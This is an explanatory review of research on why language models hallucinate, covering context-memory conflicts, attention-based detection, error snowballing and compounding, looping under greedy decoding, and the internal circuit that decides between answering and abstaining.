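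*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes a similar split between "memory heads" and "context heads", which have opposite effects in the middle and later layers. Stored knowledge can also override the context when it shouldn't. *ReDeEP* (2024) examined answers based on retrieved documents, where the answer should come from the document. In hallucinated answers, feed-forward layers added more stored knowledge, and copying heads used the document less accurately, than when the model knew the truthful answer.

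### Misleading passages and false premises

An irrelevant passage can displace an answer that a model would otherwise get right. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of asking who directed *The Dark Knight* after a passage about medieval poetry. It cites tests by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded the answer they had learned in more than 60 percent of such cases. This effect is much larger than the small drop in the right token's logit that Niu and colleagues measured after irrelevant sentences. This may be because a passage followed by a question resembles a reading test, in which the answer should come from the passage. The passage may therefore lower the prior of any answer that it does not contain.

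Models follow false passages more often when the passages read well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports Xie and colleagues' finding that models followed fluent false passages 96 percent of the time, but followed passages in which only a name had been swapped less often, because these no longer made sense as a whole.

The way a prompt presents a claim can matter as much as the claim itself. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and changed only how strongly the prompt endorsed it. One version read "The grass is definitely purple," while another called the same claim an unverified rumour. They asked for the colour of grass and compared the logits of twelve colours. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, chose the false colour for about 90 percent of the strongly worded claims and 14 percent of the rumours.

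The word "definitely" adds no evidence about grass, but it changes which answer the surrounding text makes likely. Other signs of authority, such as a credible source or an apparent consensus, also mattered. A speaker's stated confidence had little effect, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point. These prompts are short and artificial. One study cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found almost no correlation in real documents between assertive wording and whether models used the information.

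A question can also contain a false premise. "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" is an example, because the Nobel committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. A good reply would begin by correcting the question, but most questions of this form are followed by a year. If only 2 percent of replies to such questions begin with a correction, the model's knowledge of the true reason for the prize must raise that share more than 25-fold before a correction becomes more likely than not. Even then, greedy decoding may select a year if the correction's probability is split between openings such as "Einstein", "Actually" and "The". The year 1921 is also strongly associated with Einstein's real prize, which further raises its probability.

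The question about the nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop works the same way, because its wording implies that the shop exists. The purple-grass experiments are similar, but there the false claim is in a separate sentence. A false premise inside a question could mislead a model more or less often, so the rates from those experiments may not apply.

### Measuring attention to the source

When a user supplies a document, the model's attention weights directly show how much it draws on that document at each step. The rest of its attention goes to the text it has already written, including any earlier mistakes.

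Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this into a measure. Suppose the context has N tokens and the model has written t − 1 tokens so far. For one attention head, let α_i be the weight on token i. The average weight per token on each part is

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

and the lookback ratio is

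$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a head puts 60 percent of its attention on a 300-token document and 40 percent on 50 new tokens. The average attention per token is 0.002 for the document and 0.008 for the new tokens, so the ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.008) = 0.2. The ratio can be low even when most of the attention goes to the document, because it compares average attention per token.

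Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant from Meta, used greedy decoding to summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions with supporting documents. Another model, GPT-4o, marked statements that the documents did not support. People who checked 70 of the summaries agreed with 97 percent of its judgements. Only 49.6 percent of the summaries and 67.8 percent of the answers were free of errors, although every prompt contained the correct information.

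A simple classifier used the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads to tell supported passages from unsupported ones. Its AUROC was 0.85 when it was trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.82 the other way around. A classifier based on hidden states did about equally well. When the lookback classifier was applied to arbitrary stretches of eight tokens, as it would be while a model is writing, its AUROC fell to 0.66.

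For some heads, more attention to the document went with accurate text, which fits the idea that models invent details when they stop looking at the source. Other heads showed the opposite pattern, with more attention to the model's own text going with accuracy, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep an answer consistent with what the model has already written. Classifiers restricted to up to 100 heads of only one kind scored no more than about 0.75, so both kinds carried useful information. Newer detectors, such as the one in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), still use the ratio as one of several inputs.

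### Whether attention weights reveal causes

Critics object that attention weights are poor evidence of why a model wrote something. A weight shows how much of a value vector a head reads, but not what the vector contains or what later layers do with the result. In GPT-2, for example, the heads that promoted "Google" and those that suppressed it all attended strongly to the same word, so their weights looked alike despite their opposite effects.

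The total attention a model gives to part of its input can also be a poor guide to how much that part affects the output. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 accurate and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, and found that a general lack of attention to the image did not explain the hallucinations. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted different kinds of message into a model's context and found that the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, though this comparison covered only 36 matched cases.

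Researchers can get around the objection by changing the attention and observing the output. In GPT-2, Ortu and colleagues took the two heads that suppress the false word and multiplied their attention to it by five. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, but true answers rose from 4 to about 50 percent. In Pythia, changing three values raised them from 30 to about 50 percent. More attention to "Google" therefore made the model write "Apple" more often, which nobody could have predicted from the size of the weights.

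The result depends on the model and the subject. In GPT-2, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true word became more common than the false one only for cars, electronics and internet companies. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found no small group of heads with comparable control, and similar changes raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The influence may be spread over more heads in that model, or their method may have missed the important ones.

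Niu and colleagues identified between 3 and 10 percent of the attention heads as responsible for contextual entrainment. When they set the output of these heads to zero, the model's predictions became similar to those it made without the distracting text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this part of the work tested only Llama-3.1-8B.

Studies of models that read images provide similar evidence. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used prompts in which the text and image disagreed. It replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output from a prompt without the conflict, which showed which heads drove hallucination and which counteracted it. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) directly shifted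 attention between the image and the text. Shifting it toward the image made descriptions match the image better, while shifting it toward the text increased hallucination.

Shih and colleagues tested hidden states instead of attention weights. They took prompts in which the stated colour was true and subtracted the average hidden state for weakly worded claims from the average for strongly worded ones, which gave a direction for authority at each layer. They then ran the false claims and swapped the component along this direction between matched prompts at eight layers, so that a rumour received the value from a firm statement and vice versa.

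The gap between the two wordings shrank by 68 percent in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo, while random directions had almost no effect. These figures combine both exchanges. If each exchange had carried over the full effect of the wording, the two rates would have swapped, a change of 200 percent. On average, then, each exchange carried over 34 percent of the effect in Qwen and 15 percent in OLMo. The direction is part of the cause, but most of the wording's effect did not pass through it.

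Their work also shows that finding information inside a model doesn't establish that the model uses it to choose an answer. In tests with facts about states and countries, a direction in the hidden state learned from one kind of fact distinguished strong from weak wording almost perfectly on the other. But changing the hidden state along that direction at any single layer barely affected which source the model followed.

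These interventions show that particular heads and directions help determine whether a model relies on the prompt or on stored knowledge. They do not support the simpler claim that a model invents things because it pays too little attention to the source overall.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The conflicts so far involve a false or distracting statement, but a harmless change in the surrounding text can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) first established which questions each model could answer correctly, then measured how often this happens. It counts any answer that differs from the dataset's as a hallucination.

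The researchers tested three open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt began with three worked examples. For each question, they collected one answer by greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. They classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They set aside the 3 to 5 percent of questions with mixed results.

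They then asked the known questions again with one worked example and a new introduction. Some introductions asked for accuracy, for instance "Offer information that is fully correct and factual." Others imitated a particular kind of speaker or a typical request for help. A fourth kind, which contained deliberate typos, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a hard test.

| Model | Known, TriviaQA | Errors on known questions | Known, Natural Questions | Errors on known questions |
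|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 3.7–4.2% | 34.5% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 4.9–6.2% | 30.8% | 10.6–13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 4.9–6.4% | 31.1% | 9.2–12.5% |

When asked for truthful answers under greedy decoding, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Both wrong answers fit the question's topic well.

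The introductions may not have caused all the errors, because the second round also had one worked example instead of three, and the published rates do not separate the two changes. Error rates were similar for all four kinds of introduction, which suggests that having fewer examples caused many of the errors. The wording still affected which questions a model got wrong. Of the questions it missed with at least one of two introductions, it missed only 29 to 47 percent with both.

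To check the distinction between errors on known and unknown questions, the researchers added a vector to the outputs of 48 attention heads, in a direction that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction, since adding a vector can bring out a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one. The few corrections on unknown questions suggest that the six-answer test missed some stored facts.

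Simhi and colleagues tested whether errors despite knowledge occur only when the right token has a narrow lead that any change of wording could reverse. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated samples agree in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

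Models' certainty was above the threshold in 9 to 43 percent of their errors on known questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. These are percentages of errors, not of all answers. If a model gets 10 percent of known questions wrong and 40 percent of those errors are made with high certainty, it makes high-certainty errors on 4 percent of known questions. "High certainty" here means above the threshold, which need not be near 100 percent.

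However, about a fifth of the post-trained Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. In the base model, the top fifth of these errors had probabilities of at least 0.5. Certainty in errors was about the same in Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version as in the smaller one.

The high-certainty errors also recurred across introductions more than chance would predict. For Llama on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under two introductions overlapped by 26 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Narrow leads therefore cannot explain all the errors on known questions. For some questions, a polite or neutral introduction is enough to put a wrong answer well ahead of one that the model had given six times out of six. Simhi and colleagues do not identify the cause.

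## How an early error shapes the rest of the answer

A misleading sentence can lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of the right one, even if the model wrote that sentence, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. Under greedy decoding, a mistake stays in that input until the answer ends. The model can still write a correction, such as "Actually, that is wrong", but this is seldom the most likely continuation after an answer opens with "Yes", because people who write "Yes" usually go on to explain why.

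### A wrong "Yes" and its justification

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had the University of Pennsylvania as an alma mater. The right answer is no, but GPT-4 began with "Yes". It then restated the question as a fact, which called for a name, and supplied John P. Hale, a real senator from New Hampshire. It said Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827, which doesn't fit the opening "Yes", then added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In a new session, the researchers asked whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, and GPT-4 replied that it was Bowdoin.

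The fact that should have counted against "Yes" was therefore available to the model, but it appeared in the wrong answer only after the "Yes". Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, where an early mistake leads to further false claims that the model labels as false when given them separately.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" predicts that early errors will snowball when a model answers before it explains and the question takes several steps to work out. In the paper's tests, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96 percent of GPT-4's answers and 98 percent of ChatGPT's. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer can't do enough computation before a single token to test whether a large number is prime or to trace a route through a large enough network of flights, so its first token is partly a guess.

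The tests used greedy decoding and three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the model had to say whether numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 were prime, and all of them were. The second set was about senators who did not exist. In the third, the model had to say whether twelve listed flights connected two cities, and they never did. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers took the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session.

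| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | GPT-4: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own false claims rejected | GPT-4: own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% |

(The 68.6 percent may be a slip, since the paper's own count, 98 of 153, comes to 64 percent.)

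The error rates look worse than they are because every question in a set had the same right answer, so the rates mainly measure how often a model opened with the wrong word. The rejection rates may also be too high. "No" was the right reply to every question about whether a prime was divisible by some factor, so a model that leaned towards "No" would have done well without any arithmetic. In Hale's case, the check did not mention the law school, which GPT-4 had invented.

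The flight questions give clearer evidence because the prompt contained everything the model needed, so missing knowledge cannot explain the error. In one answer, GPT-4 connected city F to city I by five flights. Four were on the list, but GPT-4 invented the other, from K to G, which joined the two halves of the route. When asked about that flight alone, with the same list in the prompt, GPT-4 rejected it.

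Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so the models wrote their reasoning before the answer. The average error rate fell to 9.4 percent for ChatGPT and 3.9 percent for GPT-4. This suggests that answering too early caused most of the errors, although the extra text also gave the models more computation. About 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked separately, so a mistake within the reasoning can also lead to more false claims. Without the added prompt, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 instead of greedy decoding lowered GPT-4's error rate only from 83.4 to 81.7 percent.

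### Training on human text, running on the model's own

Zhang and colleagues think snowballing probably results from exposure bias. In training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, which it doesn't do in ordinary training.

Language models are trained on human text but generate by continuing their own, and researchers disagree about how much this mismatch, called exposure bias, matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) proposes testing whether a model continues human text much better than its own, as it should if the mismatch does serious damage. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites that paper among those that questioned the effect, and argues that the effect is important. It treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies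 an expert and small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated. Models with less exposure bias, measured by accumulated error, wrote better text, though this is only a correlation.

Snowballing can also occur without exposure bias. A model that predicted human text perfectly would still tend to follow a wrong "Yes" with a justification, because human writers do. It would also assign mistakes a higher probability in a text that already contained some. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports a result that fits both explanations. Models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately and more confidently after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, even though the last digit can be computed without the earlier ones.

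Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how past errors affect a model's accuracy in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. This was also true of models with more than 200 billion parameters. Those models were almost perfect after an error-free history, so the length of the text alone did not explain their mistakes.

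This is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, at least from one turn to the next. It does not show whether the cause is lack of practice or faithful prediction. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, since a run of wrong totals is also a pattern. Training a model on its own output with reinforcement learning could reduce the problem under either explanation.

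### Whether errors must compound

LeCun (2024), in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that models which write one token after another are "doomed". If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

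The same arithmetic applies to whole claims. If a biography makes 30 independent claims, each with a 3 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{30} = 1-0.40 = 0.60$$

The average number of errors per biography is 0.9 whether or not the claims are independent, but the figure of 60 percent for biographies with at least one error assumes that they are. That share would be 3 percent if each biography were either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 90 percent if no biography contained more than one error.

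Under greedy decoding, the 3 percent error rate has to be a frequency over many prompts, and some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half the biographies are of famous people and contain no errors, while the other half are of obscure people and have an error rate of 6 percent per claim. The average is still 3 percent, but only 42 percent of the biographies contain an error.

Snowballing changes the number of errors in a different way. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches it with a simple formula for the failure probability at step t:

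$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

Here q̄ is the failure probability when all earlier steps are correct, and c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. The paper offers this as a rough intuition and does not fit it to data. With q̄ at 3 percent and an illustrative c of 0.05, the thirtieth claim is wrong 12 percent of the time, and the average biography contains two errors instead of 0.9. The share of biographies with no errors stays at 40 percent, because snowballing can begin only after a first mistake.

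Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that no error is ever repaired. He proposes comparing the formula with a model that can recover from errors, but reports no measurements. Suppose a chain of reasoning has a 3 percent chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 30 percent chance per step of recovering. In the long run, it is correct about 91 percent of the time (0.30/0.33). A LessWrong commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it.

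Recovering from an early error helps most when only the final result counts, as in a calculation. In a biography, the reader sees every sentence, and a false one remains false even if all the later ones are right.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens are critical decisions and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If each of 100 tokens has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole answer is correct 37 percent of the time. If only nine of those tokens can be wrong, at the same rate, it is correct 91 percent of the time. But the second calculation also assumes far fewer errors overall. If the nine tokens produce as many errors on average as all 100 did in the first case, each has an error rate of 11 percent, and the answer is correct only 35 percent of the time.

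Their argument therefore depends on critical tokens becoming rarer as a text gets longer, a hypothesis they have not measured. It may hold for an essay that develops one idea, but it is less likely to hold for a list of dates, where every entry is a new decision.

### Models that check their own reasoning

The snowballing results are from 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered at once. Developers have since trained reasoning models, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, to write a long chain of working before they answer. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, so part of the benefit may come from starting each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped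 models without the reasoning mode.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery within a single chain of reasoning. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine of their open models could solve, cut each model's reasoning at one of five points and inserted a disturbance, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They then sampled eight continuations from each point. In most cases, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

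Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After a false rule about multiplying by nine, for instance, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning so far, which removed many such phrases, the models expressed less doubt afterwards and gave more wrong answers, even though the reasoning's content was the same. Recovery also took more text. A false fact lengthened the reasoning by 11 to 21 percent in seven of the nine models, and by much more in the other two.

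These results don't show that the models would catch their own mistakes equally well, because another model had written the inserted errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct when a user presents them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the figure covers 14 open models without reasoning training. The models rarely wrote words such as "Wait" after their own errors, but inserting "Wait" prompted some corrections. In these cases the model could correct the error, but the tokens that would have started the correction ranked too low.

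Newer models can also build on false statements in the prompt. *PHRBench* (2026) added true or false background to questions in science and programming and ran 18 models at a temperature of 0.7. False background lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2. Relatively few responses both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer.

Reasoning protects less reliably against errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out. Such errors can snowball within the reasoning itself. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question on which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was set to reason briefly, considered a few possibilities and then abstained. With more reasoning, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was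 wrong. Wrong answers recurred more often in longer reasoning, frequently with invented details.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning can help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss, partly because related facts lead it to the answer. But if the model invents those related facts, its final answer is less likely to be right. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more overall. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this seems to depend on how they are trained, since worked examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no matched comparison in which a method improved reasoning while making a model less factually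 reliable.

### When the facts run out

Errors can also accumulate late in an answer because the model has run out of correct facts it can produce. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created this situation with 95 prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" (there are only five). They had several families of open models continue the lists, mostly under greedy decoding, and marked each entry as correct, a repetition of an earlier entry, or a hallucination, which they define as a claim that is untrue relative to the training text and the prompt.

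"From Loops to Oops" describes three fallbacks for a model that lacks the facts. The simplest is to repeat earlier text word for word. The second is degenerate text, which follows a fixed pattern with small changes, such as a series of nearly identical web addresses. The most complex is hallucination. In the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training text, larger models gave more correct answers, repeated themselves less and hallucinated more. Longer training had the same effect, and training to follow instructions did too in most cases.

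When the lists were about invented people, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, no correct entry was possible. The share of hallucinated entries was about 15 percent in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30 percent in larger ones. Removing the demand for 25 entries from the original prompts did not change the pattern. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Gaps in a stronger model's knowledge may therefore be harder to notice, because an invented name, unlike a repeated one, looks like an answer. Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest models tested, was a partial exception after instruction training because it often ended the list early or changed the subject.

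The same fallbacks appeared in reverse order within a single answer. Pythia-12B almost always listed correct entries first, then invented ones, and then repeated itself. Repetitions came last partly because the scoring counts an entry as a repetition only if it has already appeared, but that does not explain why correct entries came before invented ones. Biographies of little-known people also became more repetitive as they grew longer. In weaker models, fewer than half the tokens were distinct after about 150 tokens, whereas Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens almost never fell below 60 percent distinct tokens.

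The late errors in these lists do not prove snowballing. An invented sixth Olympic colour may make an invented seventh more likely, but the model had no correct seventh colour to give anyway. Sampling reduces the repetition, but Ivgi and colleagues found that it also increases hallucination.

### Why greedy decoding gets stuck in loops

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) drew wide attention to how language models repeat themselves when decoding favours the most probable text. It proposed nucleus sampling, which draws at random from a small set of the most probable tokens. Better instruction training later made such repetition less common, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training text often restates facts and starts again.

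In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics competition. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training text, looped in only 4 percent. A perfect copy would not loop more than the original, so the researchers conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause.

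Suppose that at some point in a proof, the larger model takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30 percent. The smaller model learns to restate the fact easily but cannot tell the right step from four others. It therefore divides the 70 percent among five steps, giving each 14 percent, and restating the fact becomes the most probable choice. In general, if restating has probability p and the model cannot distinguish n possible steps, greedy decoding restates whenever

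$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The text then returns to the same point, and greedy decoding keeps restating the fact as long as the ranking there is unchanged. Sampling would leave the loop 70 percent of the time by taking one of the five steps, though often a wrong one. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, while choosing one of the five paths at random would have succeeded in 20 percent.

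Loops can form even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the five paths were equally likely in the training text, but the trained model gave some of them slightly higher probabilities. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same one or two paths and reached the goal in 44 percent of cases. The top-ranked path stayed the same between successive visits about 80 percent of the time. The second-ranked path also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, although greedy decoding never chose it, which suggests that the model was not just copying its earlier choices. Training on text that favoured untried paths removed the loops.

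Pipis and colleagues found that real models assigned increasing probability to the next repetition as a loop continued. They reproduced this effect in the puzzle by making only one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. Under greedy decoding, a loop may therefore continue until the text reaches a length limit, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) points out.

A loop can also repeat a reasoning mistake. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same error and contradiction several times. Restarting did not help because the wrong step was still the most probable one.

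## Why the model answers instead of saying it does not know

A gap in a model's knowledge leads to an unsupported statement only if the model answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and any of them could have replied "I don't know". Researchers have looked for the reason models answer anyway, both inside the network and in how developers train and grade models.

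### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this choice in ten open assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all under greedy decoding. They listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I", "Sorry", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a prompt x, let c\* be the answering token with the highest logit and a\* the abstaining token with the highest logit. The commit-abstain margin is

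$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

If the top answering token has a logit of 14 and the top abstaining token has a logit of 12.5, the margin (answering minus abstaining) is 1.5, and the model begins an answer under greedy decoding. It would begin an abstention if the margin were negative.

The sign of the margin therefore gives the type of the first token by definition. To check the rest of the response, the researchers let each model write up to 256 tokens. The sign matched the whole response in 97.6 percent of cases. Most of the exceptions began as an answer and became an abstention partway through. Responses that start as answers thus seldom turn into abstentions, which fits the earlier evidence on snowballing.

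The test questions came from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from each. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require facts from several documents, one of which is missing. The table shows averages across the ten models.

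| Question set | Unanswerable, but the model leaned towards answering | Answerable, but the model leaned towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |
| Average | 27% | 29% |

Qwen 3.5 9B leaned towards answering on 11 percent of the unanswerable questions, the lowest share of any model, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest share, at 41 percent. Qwen's share was low partly because the model tended to abstain in general. It also leaned towards abstaining on 45 percent of the questions it could have answered. The MuSiQue results show the same trade-off between answering unanswerable questions and abstaining on answerable ones.

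The margin still partly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but many unanswerable questions had margins above zero.

The 27 percent figure measures failures to abstain, not all of which are inventions. In one of the paper's examples, a passage reports that many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The paper counts this as an unsupported answer, although the reply accurately corrects the question.

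None of the tests covers a question like Edda Marwick's birthplace, which has a true answer that the training text omits. Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to unanswerable questions, so the rate for missing facts could be higher or lower.

### Finding the parts of the network that decide

Because the attention heads and feed-forward layers each add their output to the final hidden state, the margin splits into one contribution from each component:

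$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (w_{c^*} - w_{a^*})^{\top} o_k(x)$$

Here o_k is the output of component k, the w's are the output vectors of the two competing tokens, and κ collects the terms that belong to no component. A positive v_k pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one pushes it towards abstaining.

To find the components that matter, the researchers multiplied each candidate's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They trained only these gates, not the model's weights, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. If a gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, they called the component commitment-promoting. If it stayed closed despite the pressure to open, they called it abstention-promoting.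 If a gate followed the pressure both times, they considered the component irrelevant.

In every model, a small set of components, between 2.0 and 11.8 percent of the total, counteracted the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues call this set the commit-abstain circuit. Its contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin in 88 percent of cases.

The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" can be misleading, because the gates respond to how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. The paper describes a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes towards answering, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate lowers the margin most where the model should abstain. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts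 2 on unanswerable ones would be labelled commitment-promoting, although its only effect is to favour abstention.

This may explain why the models answered more often when the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, which would otherwise be puzzling. On average, 31.7 percent of all decisions changed from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4 percent changed the other way.

### Why the push towards abstaining falls short

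The researchers also followed the margin from layer to layer. It rose through the first 80 percent of the layers, whether the model went on to abstain correctly or to answer an unanswerable question. In the correct abstentions, it then dropped sharply below zero. In the unsupported answers, it kept rising until about 90 percent of the way through and then dropped too little.

In one example, Llama 3B answered "Yes" when asked whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which the test classifies as an open research question. A single feed-forward layer about two-thirds of the way through the network added 8.27 to the margin. The last feed-forward layer subtracted 2.73, but the final margin was still 7.94.

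Nguyen and colleagues tested the strength of each side by multiplying the outputs of the circuit's components. Tripling the outputs of components that promote abstention reduced unsupported answers from 29.6 to 19.7 percent of unanswerable questions, but increased needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent of answerable ones. Tripling the outputs of components that promote committing to an answer had the opposite effect, of about the same size.

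The two sets of components differed in effect only under extreme scaling. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 reduced needless abstentions to below 1 percent, while multiplying the abstention-promoting components by the same factor left unsupported answers at about 26 percent. The researchers conclude that the abstention signal is too weak to guarantee an abstention by itself. But a factor of 1,000 overwhelms everything else in the hidden state, which never happens in normal use, so the roughly equal effects at a factor of three deserve more weight.

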